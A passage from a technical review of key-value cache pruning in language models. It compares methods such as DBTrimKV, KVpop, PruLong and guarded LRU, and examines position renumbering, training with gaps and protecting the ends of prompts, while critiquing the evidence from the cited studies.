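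Bui and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images and video, on seven benchmarks. They also tested a smaller Qwen model on long conversations about images, with Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score with the full cache. Each budget is the average number of cache entries per head.

| Test and method | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 128 |
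|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and video reasoning, DBTrimKV | 103.3 | 103.7 | 101.5 | 98.3 |
| Image and video reasoning, SnapKV | 58.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 | 35.6 |
| Conversations about images, DBTrimKV | not reported | 114.5 | 108.3 | 104.1 |
| Conversations about images, SnapKV | not reported | 96.7 | 80.5 | 64.0 |

DBTrimKV's lead over SnapKV is too large to be an accident, and it supports the milder version of the claim, that learned scores can preserve almost all of a model's ability with a few hundred entries per head. TrimKV, an earlier version that gives each head a fixed budget, reached 97.0 percent on the reasoning tests at 1,024 entries and 68.1 percent at 128, so much of DBTrimKV's advantage at small budgets comes from letting heads compete for space.

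The gains over the full cache are less certain. At 1,024 entries, two of the seven reasoning tests account for about 70 percent of the average gain. On one of them, MathVision, accuracy rose from 48.68 to 52.63 percent. That is a difference of 12 of the test's 304 problems, which could be due to chance. The gain also disappeared when the researchers scored entries by their expected usefulness over five steps instead of two. Accuracy at the same budget was then 46.05 percent, lower than with the full cache.

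On short questions about images, where the model writes only a few words, the method came within one percent of the full cache but never beat it. The paper reports the largest gains on tasks with long answers, including AIME24, a mathematics competition. However, according to the December 2026 version, a reader found an error in how the full-cache results for AIME24 had been combined, so that test is not the best evidence for the claim.

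Bui and colleagues also ran a text-only test in chunked prefill, the setting in which Locret works. With Phi-3-mini and 1,024 entries per head, DBTrimKV answered 31.44 percent of the questions in LongBench-V2 correctly, compared with 28.79 percent for the full cache and 28.41 percent for Locret. They describe this as a 9.2 percent improvement over the full cache, but the questions have four options, so all the scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The percentages fit a set of 264 questions, of which DBTrimKV got 83 right and the full cache 76.

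The LongBench results of Feng, Guo and colleagues are independent evidence that less context can help. On RepoBench-P, which asks a model to complete code using files from the same project, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.36 with the full cache and 55.40 with DefensiveKV, which kept 20 percent of the cache. StreamingLLM reached 60.66, although it doesn't score entries. So pruning can improve a model's output, even without scoring entries. But the effect depends on the model. With Mistral-7B, StreamingLLM lowered the score on the same task from 60.47 to 46.91.

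### What has to be trained

Bui and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train only the gates, which make up 0.43 percent of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training took about 12 hours on four H100 processors. It penalizes the gates when they select more entries to keep than the budget allows. The study tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the method works equally well on much larger ones.

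For the conversation test, the researchers trained the gates on 45,000 conversations from the same collection as the benchmark, while the full-cache model had no such training. Part of the 14 percent gain over the full cache may therefore come from what the gates learned about this kind of conversation rather than from removing distractors. A full-cache model with a similar small add-on, trained on the same conversations, would be a fairer baseline.

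The kind of training data matters a great deal. For AIME24, the researchers trained one set of gates for Qwen3-4B on mathematics and another on general question answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | 512 entries | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates trained on mathematics | 71.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Gates trained on general questions | 36.7 | 56.2 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
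| SnapKV | 1.2 | 15.7 | 41.1 | 62.4 |

Both sets of gates beat SnapKV at every budget, so the model's near-total failure with SnapKV at 512 entries was not inevitable at that size. But at 512 entries, the model solved about half as many problems with the gates trained on general questions as with those trained on mathematics. At 4,096 entries the difference was about four points, because a large cache has more room for entries that are scored too low.

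## Explanation four: the model was never trained on a context with holes

Better importance scores change which entries stay in the cache, but the model must still compute with an incomplete context. Developers train language models on unbroken text, in which each token can attend to every token before it. A cache with gaps is therefore unfamiliar input, and a model may fail on it even when the missing entries hold nothing it needs. If so, training a model on contexts with gaps should prevent collapse even if the system keeps the same entries.

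Position numbers are the most concrete example of unfamiliar input. The attention formula ignores the order of the entries, so a model needs position information to tell whether a token is one step back or a thousand. *Decouple and Cache* (2026), a paper on pruning for live video, warns that jumps in the position numbers may expose a model to conditions it didn't see in training.

### Position numbers after a deletion

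Most open models use rotary position encoding. The model splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_m stands for the rotation at position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_{n−m} k)

The rotation's effect on the dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a query arrow and a key arrow of length 1 point the same way before rotation, and each position turns them by 0.1 radians. Their dot product is cos 0.3, or about 0.96, when the tokens are 3 positions apart, and cos 3, or about −0.99, when they are 30 apart. Different pairs of coordinates turn at different speeds, so a head can learn to favour, for example, the token just before the current one. The values are not rotated.

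After deleting entries, a system can leave the numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged or renumber them. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a cache that still holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8:

| Choice | Numbers of the kept tokens | Number of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original numbers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| Renumber | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 7 |

If the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, every distance stays correct, but no token occupies positions 4 and 5. Renumbering closes this hole by moving the older tokens closer. Token 3 is now four places before the next token instead of six, and token 6 appears to follow token 3 directly, although the text between them is missing. Neither arrangement occurred in training.

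Xiao and colleagues renumber the positions of the tokens kept in the cache, and call this crucial to their method, because their streams run far beyond the roughly 4,000 tokens that Llama-2 can handle. With the original numbers, positions would soon exceed any in the training data. Renumbering removes both the gaps between positions and the positions that are too large, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused the failures.

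Locret also renumbers the entries it keeps, yet without a recent window it failed completely on hidden numbers. A model can evidently collapse even when its position numbers have no jumps.

### Scattered entries near the length limit

Poudel (2025), in *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs*, attributes breakdowns in long conversations to position numbers. The study tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, on conversations that often exceeded 30 turns. The model kept its cache between turns, and pruning began once the cache exceeded 600 MB, or about 5,600 tokens by the paper's count. One strategy, AttentionTop, aimed to keep the 99 percent of tokens that received the most attention. Another kept only the first 2,000 tokens of the conversation.

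Without pruning, the model repeated the user's prompt once the cache held more than 8,800 tokens, and wrote nonsense beyond 15,000. Pruning with AttentionTop didn't prevent such failures. In one conversation, it cut a cache of just over 8,000 tokens to about 7,600, and the model answered a simple request for a short sales pitch with repetitive, incoherent text. When the cache kept only the first 2,000 tokens, the model wrote a full and relevant pitch where the unpruned model had repeated the request. Poudel concludes that removing scattered tokens scrambles the position signals, and that a shorter unbroken block can be better than a longer one with holes.

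The design doesn't support such a specific conclusion. The AttentionTop cache was close to the model's limit, where the unpruned model also broke down, and the reply before the pruning step had already ended in repetition. The early block was unbroken but much shorter. A fair test would compare it with 2,000 scattered tokens, or compare two caches of 7,600 tokens, one with holes and one without. The argument also rests mainly on example dialogues, and their token counts imply that AttentionTop kept about 95 percent of the tokens, not 99.

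The software may also have numbered new tokens incorrectly. According to the paper, the kept entries still carry their original positions, but the cache's internal token count shrinks to match its new length. New tokens would then be numbered from the shorter count. If a cache of 8,000 tokens shrinks to 7,600, the next token gets the number 7,600, while recent entries still carry numbers up to 7,999. Up to 400 earlier tokens would then have the same number as the new one or a higher number, which never happens in training. Keeping only the first 2,000 tokens avoids the conflict, because the next token gets the next number in sequence. The study's results may therefore reflect inconsistent numbering rather than holes in the context.

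### Testing the numbering alone

In *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, Hong and Zhang (2026) kept the same cache entries and changed only their position numbers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on three sets of questions about long chat histories, with six methods for choosing which tenth of the history to keep. The system processed each question after the pruning. Renumbering gave better answers than the original numbers in 32 of 36 comparisons and added about 1 to 3 percent to the time per request.

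The gain from renumbering varied a lot. On the LongMemEval-S question set, it raised Llama's accuracy from 23.6 to 35.4 percent when BM25, a keyword search method, chose the entries. The full cache scored 27.4 percent. With SnapKV, the gain was less than one point. Three of the four losses came from Llama on a set that, judging by its scores, has only 88 questions, so the largest of them, 5.7 points, amounts to five questions.

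A further test on Qwen2-7B separated the numbers of the kept entries from those of the question:

| Numbers of the kept entries | Numbers of the question | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 26.4 |
| Consecutive | Original | 8.4 |
| Consecutive | Continue from the kept entries | 36.2 |

Inconsistent numbering did by far the most damage. Poudel's software seems to have made the opposite mistake, with original numbers on the kept entries and new ones on later tokens. Consistent numbers with jumps lowered accuracy by about ten points in this test but didn't make the model collapse. It still scored twice as high as the 12.6 percent it reached with its full cache.

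In other studies, the effect of renumbering depended on the model and the kind of input. In *SelKV* (2026), switching off renumbering caused repetition loops in about 15 percent of answers from models with short context limits. In models with long limits, renumbering could harm retrieval when the system deleted more than three quarters of the cache, so the researchers turned it off by default for those models. *Reroute, Don't Remove* (2026) found that renumbering made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, substantially worse at answering questions about pictures and locating objects in them. The position number of an image token helps the model work out which part of the picture the token comes from, and renumbering removes that information.

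Distance can also be a problem when the right entries are in the cache. *PACE* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on coding sessions of 100,000 tokens with a budget of 2,048 tokens. The first steps of a session defined names and rules, and much later steps required code that used them. The system used the agent's plan to protect these definitions, and 99.6 percent of the needed tokens were in the cache. Even so, the share of correct results was 93 percent when the definitions were 2,000 tokens earlier and 64 percent when they were 90,000 tokens earlier.

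Renumbering the cache whenever the position numbers approached 8,192 kept the results between 97 and 100 percent at every distance. The versions without renumbering declined, and YaRN may have contributed, since they also used this technique, which stretches rotary encoding so that a model can accept longer texts. But Chatterjee also tried renumbering only near Qwen3-8B's normal limit of 40,960, without YaRN, and the results were still worse than with the lower limit. Long distances therefore seem to make entries harder to use even within the model's normal range. An unpruned context has the same distances, so this problem is not specific to holes.

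Renumbering loses accuracy in very long sessions. The software usually stores keys after rotation, so to renumber a key it rotates the stored vector by the difference between the old and new positions. This rotation is mathematically exact, but the numbers have only 16 bits, so each rotation adds a rounding error. When Chatterjee simulated the rounding of a session of a million tokens, the success rate fell from 100 to 84 percent. Calculating the key for each new position from one saved copy fixed this.

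Renumbering also can't restore deleted content. In sessions of two million tokens, the system passed every check with both the plan and renumbering, but only 13 percent with renumbering alone.

### Training with a pruned cache

Even with suitable numbers, a pruned cache still lacks entries that the model had available throughout training. Several groups have therefore trained models with part of the cache missing. KVpop, the method of Hauzenberger and colleagues, works as follows in each head:

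1. The cache always keeps the first 4 tokens as attention sinks and the 256 most recent tokens.
2. When a token leaves the recent window, a small network scores it from its key, its value and a running memory of the text. By then, this memory includes the tokens that followed it in the window.
3. The token competes with older tokens for a fixed number of places. Scores fall slowly with age, so that old tokens don't occupy places indefinitely.
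4. The system deletes the token with the lowest score.

The scoring network learns to predict how much attention a token will receive after it leaves the window. For token t, the target is based on

m_t = (1 / N_t) Σ_{d ≥ t+w} p_{d→t}

Here p_{d→t} is the attention weight that a later token d gives to token t, w is the length of the window, and N_t is the number of later tokens in the sum. Attention inside the window doesn't count, because the cache keeps every token there. Training compares each token that leaves the window with the lowest-ranked token that these targets would keep in the cache, and corrects the network if it ranks the two in the wrong order.

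At the same time, training adjusts the language model's weights so that its predictions with the pruned cache match those of the original model with a full cache. This took 2,000 steps on mathematical reasoning texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested the result on problems from AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition. The table gives the share of the full-cache score that each method kept, in percent:

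| Method | Model trained with gaps | Qwen3-4B, 4,096 entries | Qwen3-4B, 2,048 | Qwen3-8B, 4,096 | Qwen3-8B, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | No | 76 | 47 | 19 | 19 |
| TOVA | No | 73 | 58 | 60 | 19 |
| StreamingLLM+ | Yes | 92 | 74 | 91 | 67 |
| DMS | Yes | 96 | 89 | 95 | 84 |
| KVpop | Yes | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

StreamingLLM and StreamingLLM+ both keep the first tokens and a recent window, but the StreamingLLM+ model was trained under this restriction. With Qwen3-4B and 2,048 cache entries, training raised the score from 47 to 74 percent without changing the rule for what to keep. Much of the original damage therefore came from how the model handled the missing text. Selection matters too, since KVpop added another 23 points by choosing well which older entries to keep.

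The even larger gain for Qwen3-8B is less reliable. StreamingLLM's scores for this model are identical at both budgets on all four problem sets, which suggests a copying error. The conclusion also gives KVpop figures between 94 and 99 percent, lower than those in the abstract and main results. The paper's listed settings add up to 2,276 entries per head instead of 2,048, so the exact budget is unclear.

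Training on mathematics didn't carry over well to code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved 35 percent with either the full cache or StreamingLLM at 2,048 entries, but only 29 percent with StreamingLLM+. KVpop reached 34 percent. Untrained pruning with StreamingLLM did little damage on this task, so training with gaps had almost no lost accuracy to recover and could only make the model worse.

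### Letting the model decide what to store

Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*, train the model and its pruning rule together on ordinary text prediction. A small network in each layer gives every new entry a number u between 0 and 1. The last 128 tokens are always available. For older tokens, training adds log u to the score before softmax, so an entry's weight is proportional to

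u × exp(q·k / √d)

An entry with u = 1 behaves normally, and one with u close to 0 has almost no influence. The last quarter of training replaces this gradual scale with a cutoff, usually 0.5, and ignores older entries whose u is below it. When the model is in use, the system deletes these entries.

There is no fixed budget and no reward for deleting entries, yet an 8.1-billion-parameter model kept only about a third of its older entries on standard benchmarks. Its average score on those benchmarks was 0.2 percent lower than that of a full-cache model with the same amount of training. On RULER, its score was 1.2 percent lower on average, but 3.9 percent lower on prompts of 32,000 tokens, the longest length in training.

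The researchers also froze a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, and trained only the pruning network. The network then kept 81.8 percent of the older entries, compared with 25.4 percent when the model could adapt. This suggests that a model that can adapt learns to concentrate useful information in fewer entries. It doesn't prove that the frozen model needed all the extra entries, because nothing in the training pushed the network to delete entries that were useless but harmless.

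### Some heads already tolerate holes

PruLong, by Bhaskar and colleagues, is based on the idea that only some attention heads need old text. Each head either uses the full cache or attends to only the first 128 tokens and the last 1,024. Training assigns each head a probability of using the full cache, then adjusts these probabilities so that the model predicts long natural texts well and the share of restricted heads moves towards a target. The language model's weights stay frozen.

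When PruLong restricted 70 percent of its heads, Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.4 on tasks that require recalling facts, compared with 95.2 with the full cache. DuoAttention, an earlier method that learns a similar division from artificial retrieval texts, scored 49.2. PruLong did worse on travel planning, which requires more reasoning. The score there fell from 55 to 38.

The recall result limits how far unfamiliarity with holes can explain collapse. Most heads had a large hole in their context, and the model still found nearly all the facts with no change to its weights. Holes seem harmless in heads that mainly use the start of the text and recent tokens.

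Bhaskar and colleagues then also updated the weights, in a related Llama model. Recall was best when the system read the prompt in blocks of 128 tokens, as it had in training, and declined when the blocks were larger. Larger blocks let the model see more recent text, so lost information can't explain the decline. The model had apparently adapted to one pattern of missing text and did worse when the pattern changed. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar gaps can hurt performance, and that training on one pattern may not prepare a model for another.

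### A deleted fact stays deleted

Training can teach a model to work around a hole in its context, but it can't restore the information that was there. Szilvasy and colleagues tested this with a task in which a model reads 32 two-digit numbers, then an instruction of more than 50 tokens, and must write the numbers in reverse order. They trained three models from scratch on only this task. The model with a full cache and the model that could select which older entries to store both learned it within about 500 training steps. The third model had access to only the last 32 tokens, and its accuracy stayed near chance.

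The third model had as much training with its restricted context as the others had with theirs, so unfamiliarity can't explain its failure. In principle, the instruction tokens could have carried information about the numbers forward, but the model didn't learn to use them that way.

### Why trained models still keep recent tokens

All these methods protect recent text, even though their training should have made gaps familiar. KVpop always keeps 256 tokens, Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention keeps 128, and PruLong gives even its restricted heads 1,024. Hauzenberger and colleagues don't report what happens when they change the length of KVpop's window. Szilvasy and colleagues do for their own method, using the smaller model:

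| Recent window | Older entries kept (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 60.7 | 2.352 |
| 8 tokens | 47.8 | 2.332 |
| 32 tokens | 33.4 | 2.321 |
| 128 tokens | 25.4 | 2.314 |
| 512 tokens | 27.5 | 2.306 |
| Full cache | 100 | 2.299 |

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity is about 10.5 with a one-token window, which contains only the current token, compared with 10.0 with the full cache. The trained model didn't collapse with this window, at least when predicting existing text, whereas Locret's untrained model failed its retrieval test without a window.

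The model made up for the missing window by storing more than twice as many entries permanently. Most tokens are probably useful only for a short time, and a window keeps them for that time and then frees the space. Without a window, the model must either store a token permanently or discard it immediately. So for a trained model with no storage limit, the window seems mainly to save memory. A system with a fixed budget can't store more entries to compensate, so it may still need the window to work at all.

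As in H2O, a window of recent tokens also lets the system wait before judging each token. In KVpop, this delay raised next-token accuracy by 0.2 percentage points compared with scoring each token immediately.

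## Does protecting both ends matter more than choosing well in between?

The first three explanations concern which entries stay in the cache, so an experiment can compare them by separately varying the scoring rule and whether the two ends of the text are protected. Garcia did this with seven pruning policies and ten models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The main tests use 162 questions from six LongBench datasets, each about a text in the prompt. Pruning starts only after prefill is complete.

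Four of the policies rank tokens by attention: H2O, SnapKV, Ada-KV and QUEST, which uses only the current query. A fifth follows StreamingLLM's rule, keeping the first four tokens and a recent window. The sixth is LRU ("least recently used"), a standard rule for computer caches that deletes whatever has gone unused for longest. The last deletes tokens at random.

Each policy ran with and without a guard, which reserves a tenth of the budget for the first tokens in the cache and another tenth for the last. With a budget of 256 entries, about 13 percent of the prompt, the guard covers 26 tokens at each end, and the policy chooses the other 204. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, which scores 0.315 without pruning:

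| Policy | No guard | Both ends guarded |
|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| Ada-KV | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| QUEST | 0.008 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| First four tokens and recent window | 0.027 | 0.184 |

Without the guard, every policy collapsed. Under LRU, 95.3 percent of the four-word fragments in the answers were repetitions, and the average answer used 127 of the 128 tokens allowed. The guard reduced repetition to 0.1 percent. A larger budget of 512 entries didn't help, as unguarded LRU still scored 0.010.

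With the guard, it mattered much less which other tokens were kept. Random deletion recovered 79 percent of the full-cache score, and the four attention-based policies each recovered 92 percent. Those four scores count as one result, because this model has only two key-value heads and the policies deleted the same tokens. Garcia also tried a small scoring model that learns from its mistakes while the system runs, but it did no better than LRU.

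### One end at a time

Guarding only one end shows how much the first two explanations each contribute. These are the scores for LRU with 256 entries:

| Guarded tokens | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.011 |
| First 26 | 0.171 |
| First 52 | 0.175 |
| Last 26 | 0.181 |
| Last 52 | 0.191 |
| First 26 and last 26 | 0.283 |

Protecting either end alone recovers a little over half of the full-cache score, and protecting more tokens at that end adds almost nothing. The two ends therefore supply different things, and neither explanation is enough by itself. The protected sections can be short. LRU scored 0.247 with 13 tokens protected at each end, and the score stopped rising beyond 26.

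The table also shows that the policy called LRU doesn't simply keep the latest tokens. If it did, it would always keep the last 26, so guarding them would change nothing, and guarding the first 26 would work as well as guarding both ends. Neither is true here. One possible reason is that all prompt tokens count as used at the same moment, which would give the policy no way to rank them by age. The collapse of unguarded LRU therefore doesn't show that a plain window of recent tokens fails.

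The unguarded versions of H2O and SnapKV are also weaker than the originals. Garcia inspected the published code of H2O, SnapKV, Ada-KV and QUEST and found that all four keep a window of recent tokens, but none protects the first tokens by position. Garcia's unguarded H2O resembles the version in H2O's own ablation that kept only high-attention tokens and scored close to chance. Garcia's results therefore show what happens when a system relies on scores alone, and aren't evidence that the released methods collapse.

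### What the guard holds

In Garcia's prompts, the first 26 tokens contain the marker that begins the text, the system instruction and about ten tokens of the passage. The last 26 contain the final words of the question, the marker that closes the user's turn and the marker that opens the model's answer. These tokens serve as instructions to the model, whereas Locret's recent window carries ordinary text from one block of the prompt to the next. Garcia's main tests can't show whether that window is necessary, because the model reads the prompt without any gaps.

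Attention scores tend to miss these tokens. In a small measurement on 30 prompts, the first token received about 75 percent of the attention that went to the start of the prompt. The other tokens near the boundaries received less than half the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. A policy that ranks tokens by attention therefore keeps the attention sink and deletes the instruction beside it.

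The guard at the end always covers the last tokens in the cache, so it moves as the model writes. After 26 answer tokens it covers only the answer, and the question can be deleted again. Garcia compared this moving guard with one that stays on the question and found almost equal scores, 0.325 and 0.323. But that test used a budget of 4,096 entries, which gives a guard of 410 tokens. An answer of 128 tokens can't push the question out of a guard that long, so the test couldn't have detected a difference. In the main tests, many correct answers are only a few words long, and the model may finish them while the guard still covers the question.

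Some newer scoring methods protect certain tokens by rule. Bilal and colleagues always keep turn markers, tool-call markers and document separators. *DropKV* (2026) computes its scores from a formula for the error caused by a single deletion, but gives the last tokens an infinite score so that they are always kept.

### Why a sink and a window failed here

With StreamingLLM's rule, Llama-2-70B answered a long stream of questions as well as it answered them one by one. Under Garcia's conditions, the same rule scored 0.027 without the guard and 0.184 with it, and 0.184 was the lowest score of any guarded policy.

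This is partly because the tasks differ. In the stream, each question was short and was still inside the window when the model answered it. Garcia's questions concern passages of up to about 1,900 tokens, so a rule that keeps the first four and last 252 tokens deletes nearly all of the passage. Garcia blames the fixed window, since the other policies can keep some tokens from the middle. Even random deletion leaves about one token in nine across the whole passage, and because the model read the passage before pruning, the remaining entries may contain information about their deleted neighbours.

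The missing passage explains why this policy does worst with the guard, but not why it collapses without one. As Garcia describes the rule, its window already contains the last 26 tokens, so the guard adds only tokens 5 to 26 of the prompt. If so, adding those 22 tokens raised the score sevenfold. They include most of the system instruction, which could matter, but LRU scored 0.181 with a guard on only the last 26 tokens and no rule protecting its first tokens. The study doesn't resolve this conflict. One possible explanation is that the policy's code differs from its description.

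The rule did much better in the DefensiveKV experiments by Feng and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B and 20 percent of the cache, StreamingLLM averaged 34.72 on LongBench, compared with 49.20 for the full cache. On HotpotQA, which Garcia also used, it scored 39.44 against 57.59. Feng and colleagues pruned the cache before the question arrived, so the question stayed whole, and their budget was larger. Keeping a sink and a window lowered accuracy considerably in that setting, but the model didn't collapse.

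### Short prompts, low scores and a single author

Garcia's main tests cap prompts at 1,920 tokens and answers at 128, and scores are low even with a full cache. Qwen2.5-3B still scored below 0.10 on 78 questions with LRU and the guard, and it scored zero on 83 percent of those with a full cache. Questions on which the model scores zero with a full cache can't be used to compare policies.

Low scores also make the policies look more alike. Garcia counts two policies as equivalent if their scores differ by less than 0.02, which is 11 percent of Phi-3.5-mini's full-cache score of 0.179. A policy could therefore lose a noticeable share of the model's ability and still count as equivalent.

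The guard also helped on longer prompts. At about 11,000 tokens, with 1,024 cache entries, it raised LRU's score from 0.208 to 0.336, compared with 0.396 for the full cache. At 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries, it raised the score from 0.008 to 0.108, compared with 0.172 for the full cache. The hybrid model Qwen3.5-27B didn't collapse even without the guard, presumably because pruning affects only a quarter of its layers. On that model, the guard raised LRU's score from 0.190 to 0.261, compared with 0.340 for the full cache.

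Garcia also tested whether the guard works when the system prunes during prefill. On 66 retrieval questions in texts of 32,000 tokens, the guard raised the score by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the system pruned during prefill, and he concludes that the result carries over. The gains were 0.013 with 2,048 cache entries and 0.020 with 512. Since a gain of 0.020 on 66 questions is about one correct answer, the match is weak evidence about chunked prefill.

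At 64,000 tokens, the balance between protection and scoring changed. Garcia hid one fact in each of 60 texts and gave the models 4,096 entries, about 6 percent of the prompt. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Full cache | LRU with guard | Ada-KV, each head choosing for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.282 | 0.112 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.803 | 0.273 | 0.803 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
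| Phi-4-mini | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.027 |

For Qwen3-4B, the guard added only 0.014 to LRU's score, while replacing LRU with Ada-KV added 0.100. LRU found almost only facts near the start of the text. A window of recent tokens would have deleted those facts, which is further evidence that LRU isn't such a window. H2O scored 0.022 even with the guard.

On the two models that could find the fact with a full cache, choosing well which tokens to keep in between mattered far more than protecting both ends. Garcia regards Ada-KV's success as a narrow exception because it appears only in models that can do this, but we can't judge a pruning method on a model that fails without pruning.

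### A second test on long reasoning

A study by one author with low baseline scores needs independent confirmation. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, provide it for models that write long chains of reasoning. They tested four models on mathematics, science and programming problems. The cache always keeps the 64 most recent tokens or more, and each method fills the rest of the budget according to its own scores. The researchers then gave every method the additional rule of never deleting any part of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 and for Phi-4-reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions:

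| Method | Qwen3-4B, scores only | Qwen3-4B, prompt kept | Phi-4, scores only | Phi-4, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| Full cache | 93.9 | 93.9 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

VaSE scores entries mainly by their value vectors, and R-KV combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for keys that resemble others in the cache. When the prompt was protected from deletion, random deletion beat all three scoring methods in both columns. These tests avoid the two main weaknesses of Garcia's, because the baselines are high and Qwen3-4B's full-cache answers to MATH-500 problems average 5,300 tokens.

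The gains were also larger for methods that had been losing more of the prompt. SnapKV, which gained the most of the three scoring methods, kept only 11 to 22 percent of the prompt's tokens per attention head in these settings. R-KV kept 26 to 67 percent and gained almost nothing.

The prompt in these tests is usually a short problem, about 90 tokens long for MATH-500. Pruning it removes the problem the model has to solve, so the effect may have more to do with lost information than with any special role of the first tokens. *Random Attention* treats the prompt as the only text the model can't reconstruct, because the reasoning that follows keeps restating whatever is still needed.

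Heads also hold separate copies of the same information. In a test that planted a fact in Qwen3-4B's reasoning and controlled which of the eight key-value heads kept it, the model answered correctly in 3 percent of trials with the best single head, 60 percent with two heads and 99 percent with all eight. Random deletion removes different tokens from each head, so some copies are more likely to survive. On MATH-500, however, deleting the same random tokens from every head lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so the restatements in the text seem to be enough there.

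Related results support the same conclusion. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) keeps the prompt and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning. This made existing models three times faster at the same performance without any training, and it outperformed a window that drops the prompt. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) deleted about 95 percent of the cache on very long multiple-choice tasks and found random sampling comparable to SnapKV and StreamingLLM, although the margins of error were wide.

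### What good scores still add

Protecting both ends can't preserve a fact that appears only once, in the middle of the text. Wang and colleagues tested this with a passcode that appeared 57 pruning rounds before the question. An old entry has about a 94 percent chance of surviving each round of random deletion, so after 57 rounds a head has only about a 3 percent chance of still holding a given token of the passcode. Random deletion never recovered the passcode. R-KV recovered it in 84 percent of trials, probably because a passcode doesn't resemble the surrounding text. VaSE recovered it in 34 percent.

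A method's ability to find one fact didn't predict its success on whole problems. TriAttention was the strongest competing method in the main comparison, yet it recovered the passcode in fewer than 2 percent of trials. In long reasoning, such facts appear to be rare outside the prompt.

In *OBCache*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested protection and scoring together more directly. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a 4,000-token text with a hidden number and calculated how much deleting each cached token would change the attention output for the first answer token. They treated the 40 tokens with the largest effect as the correct selection. They then counted how many of these each scoring method picked, first with all 40 places filled by score, then with 20 places reserved for the most recent tokens and the other 20 filled by score.

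Reserving the 20 places improved the match with the correct selection, because it offsets the advantage that old tokens have in accumulated scores. Better scores also improved the match. But the test covers only one output token and measures agreement on which tokens matter, so it doesn't show that a model collapses without the reserved places.

Further experiments show that scoring the tokens in between still matters when both ends are protected. The researchers measured perplexity on long books with a budget of 1,024 tokens, always keeping the first four tokens and a recent window. Choosing the other tokens by their own scores gave lower perplexity than using H2O's scores, which in turn gave lower perplexity than filling the whole budget with recent text.

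Replacing Ada-KV's scores helped more when the system had to prune the cache before receiving the question. On RULER prompts of 4,000 tokens, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0 to 55.0 percent in that case, and from 75.7 to 81.6 percent when the question was available during pruning.

DefensiveKV's large gains belong to the same pattern, since all the methods that Feng and colleagues compare begin with the end of the prompt protected. Expressed as shares of the full-cache score, their results are close to Garcia's:

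| Study and model | Ends kept, simple rule in between | Ends kept, best scores per head |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, Mistral-7B | 80% (LRU) | 95% (Ada-KV) |
| Garcia, Phi-3.5-mini | 79% (LRU) | 93% (Ada-KV) |
| Feng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 71% (StreamingLLM) | 95% (DefensiveKV) |
| Feng and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 62% (StreamingLLM) | 96% (DefensiveKV) |

Garcia's budget is 13 percent of the prompt and Feng and colleagues' is 20 percent, so the exact figures aren't comparable. But in both studies, a simple rule recovers most of the task score once the ends are protected, and good token scores recover most of the rest. Garcia calls the second gain small because it is 0.026 to 0.035, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 from protecting the ends. It is still about 70 percent of the loss that remained after the ends were protected.

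Garcia's main comparison also understates the benefit of scoring because it makes all heads keep the same tokens. The gain appeared when each head could keep a different set, as in the original Ada-KV.

The average hides large differences between tasks. With 20 percent of the cache, StreamingLLM scored 65.61 on one of LongBench's code-completion sets, slightly above the full cache's 63.44. On a task that asks which of many passages matches a summary, it scored 29.50, while DefensiveKV scored 100.00 and the full cache 99.50. Recent text is enough for the code-completion set, but matching the summary depends on one passage that could be anywhere in the context.

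Protecting the ends is a way of choosing entries. Giving the instruction and the question an infinite score is a good guess about what the model will need, and it corrects a known fault of attention scores. The third explanation is therefore compatible with the first two. Systems collapse because they delete the wrong entries, and in Garcia's tests the most damaging deletions were at the ends of the prompt. In DefensiveKV's tests those entries were already protected, which left the harder problem of choosing the right ones in the middle.

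### The missing comparison

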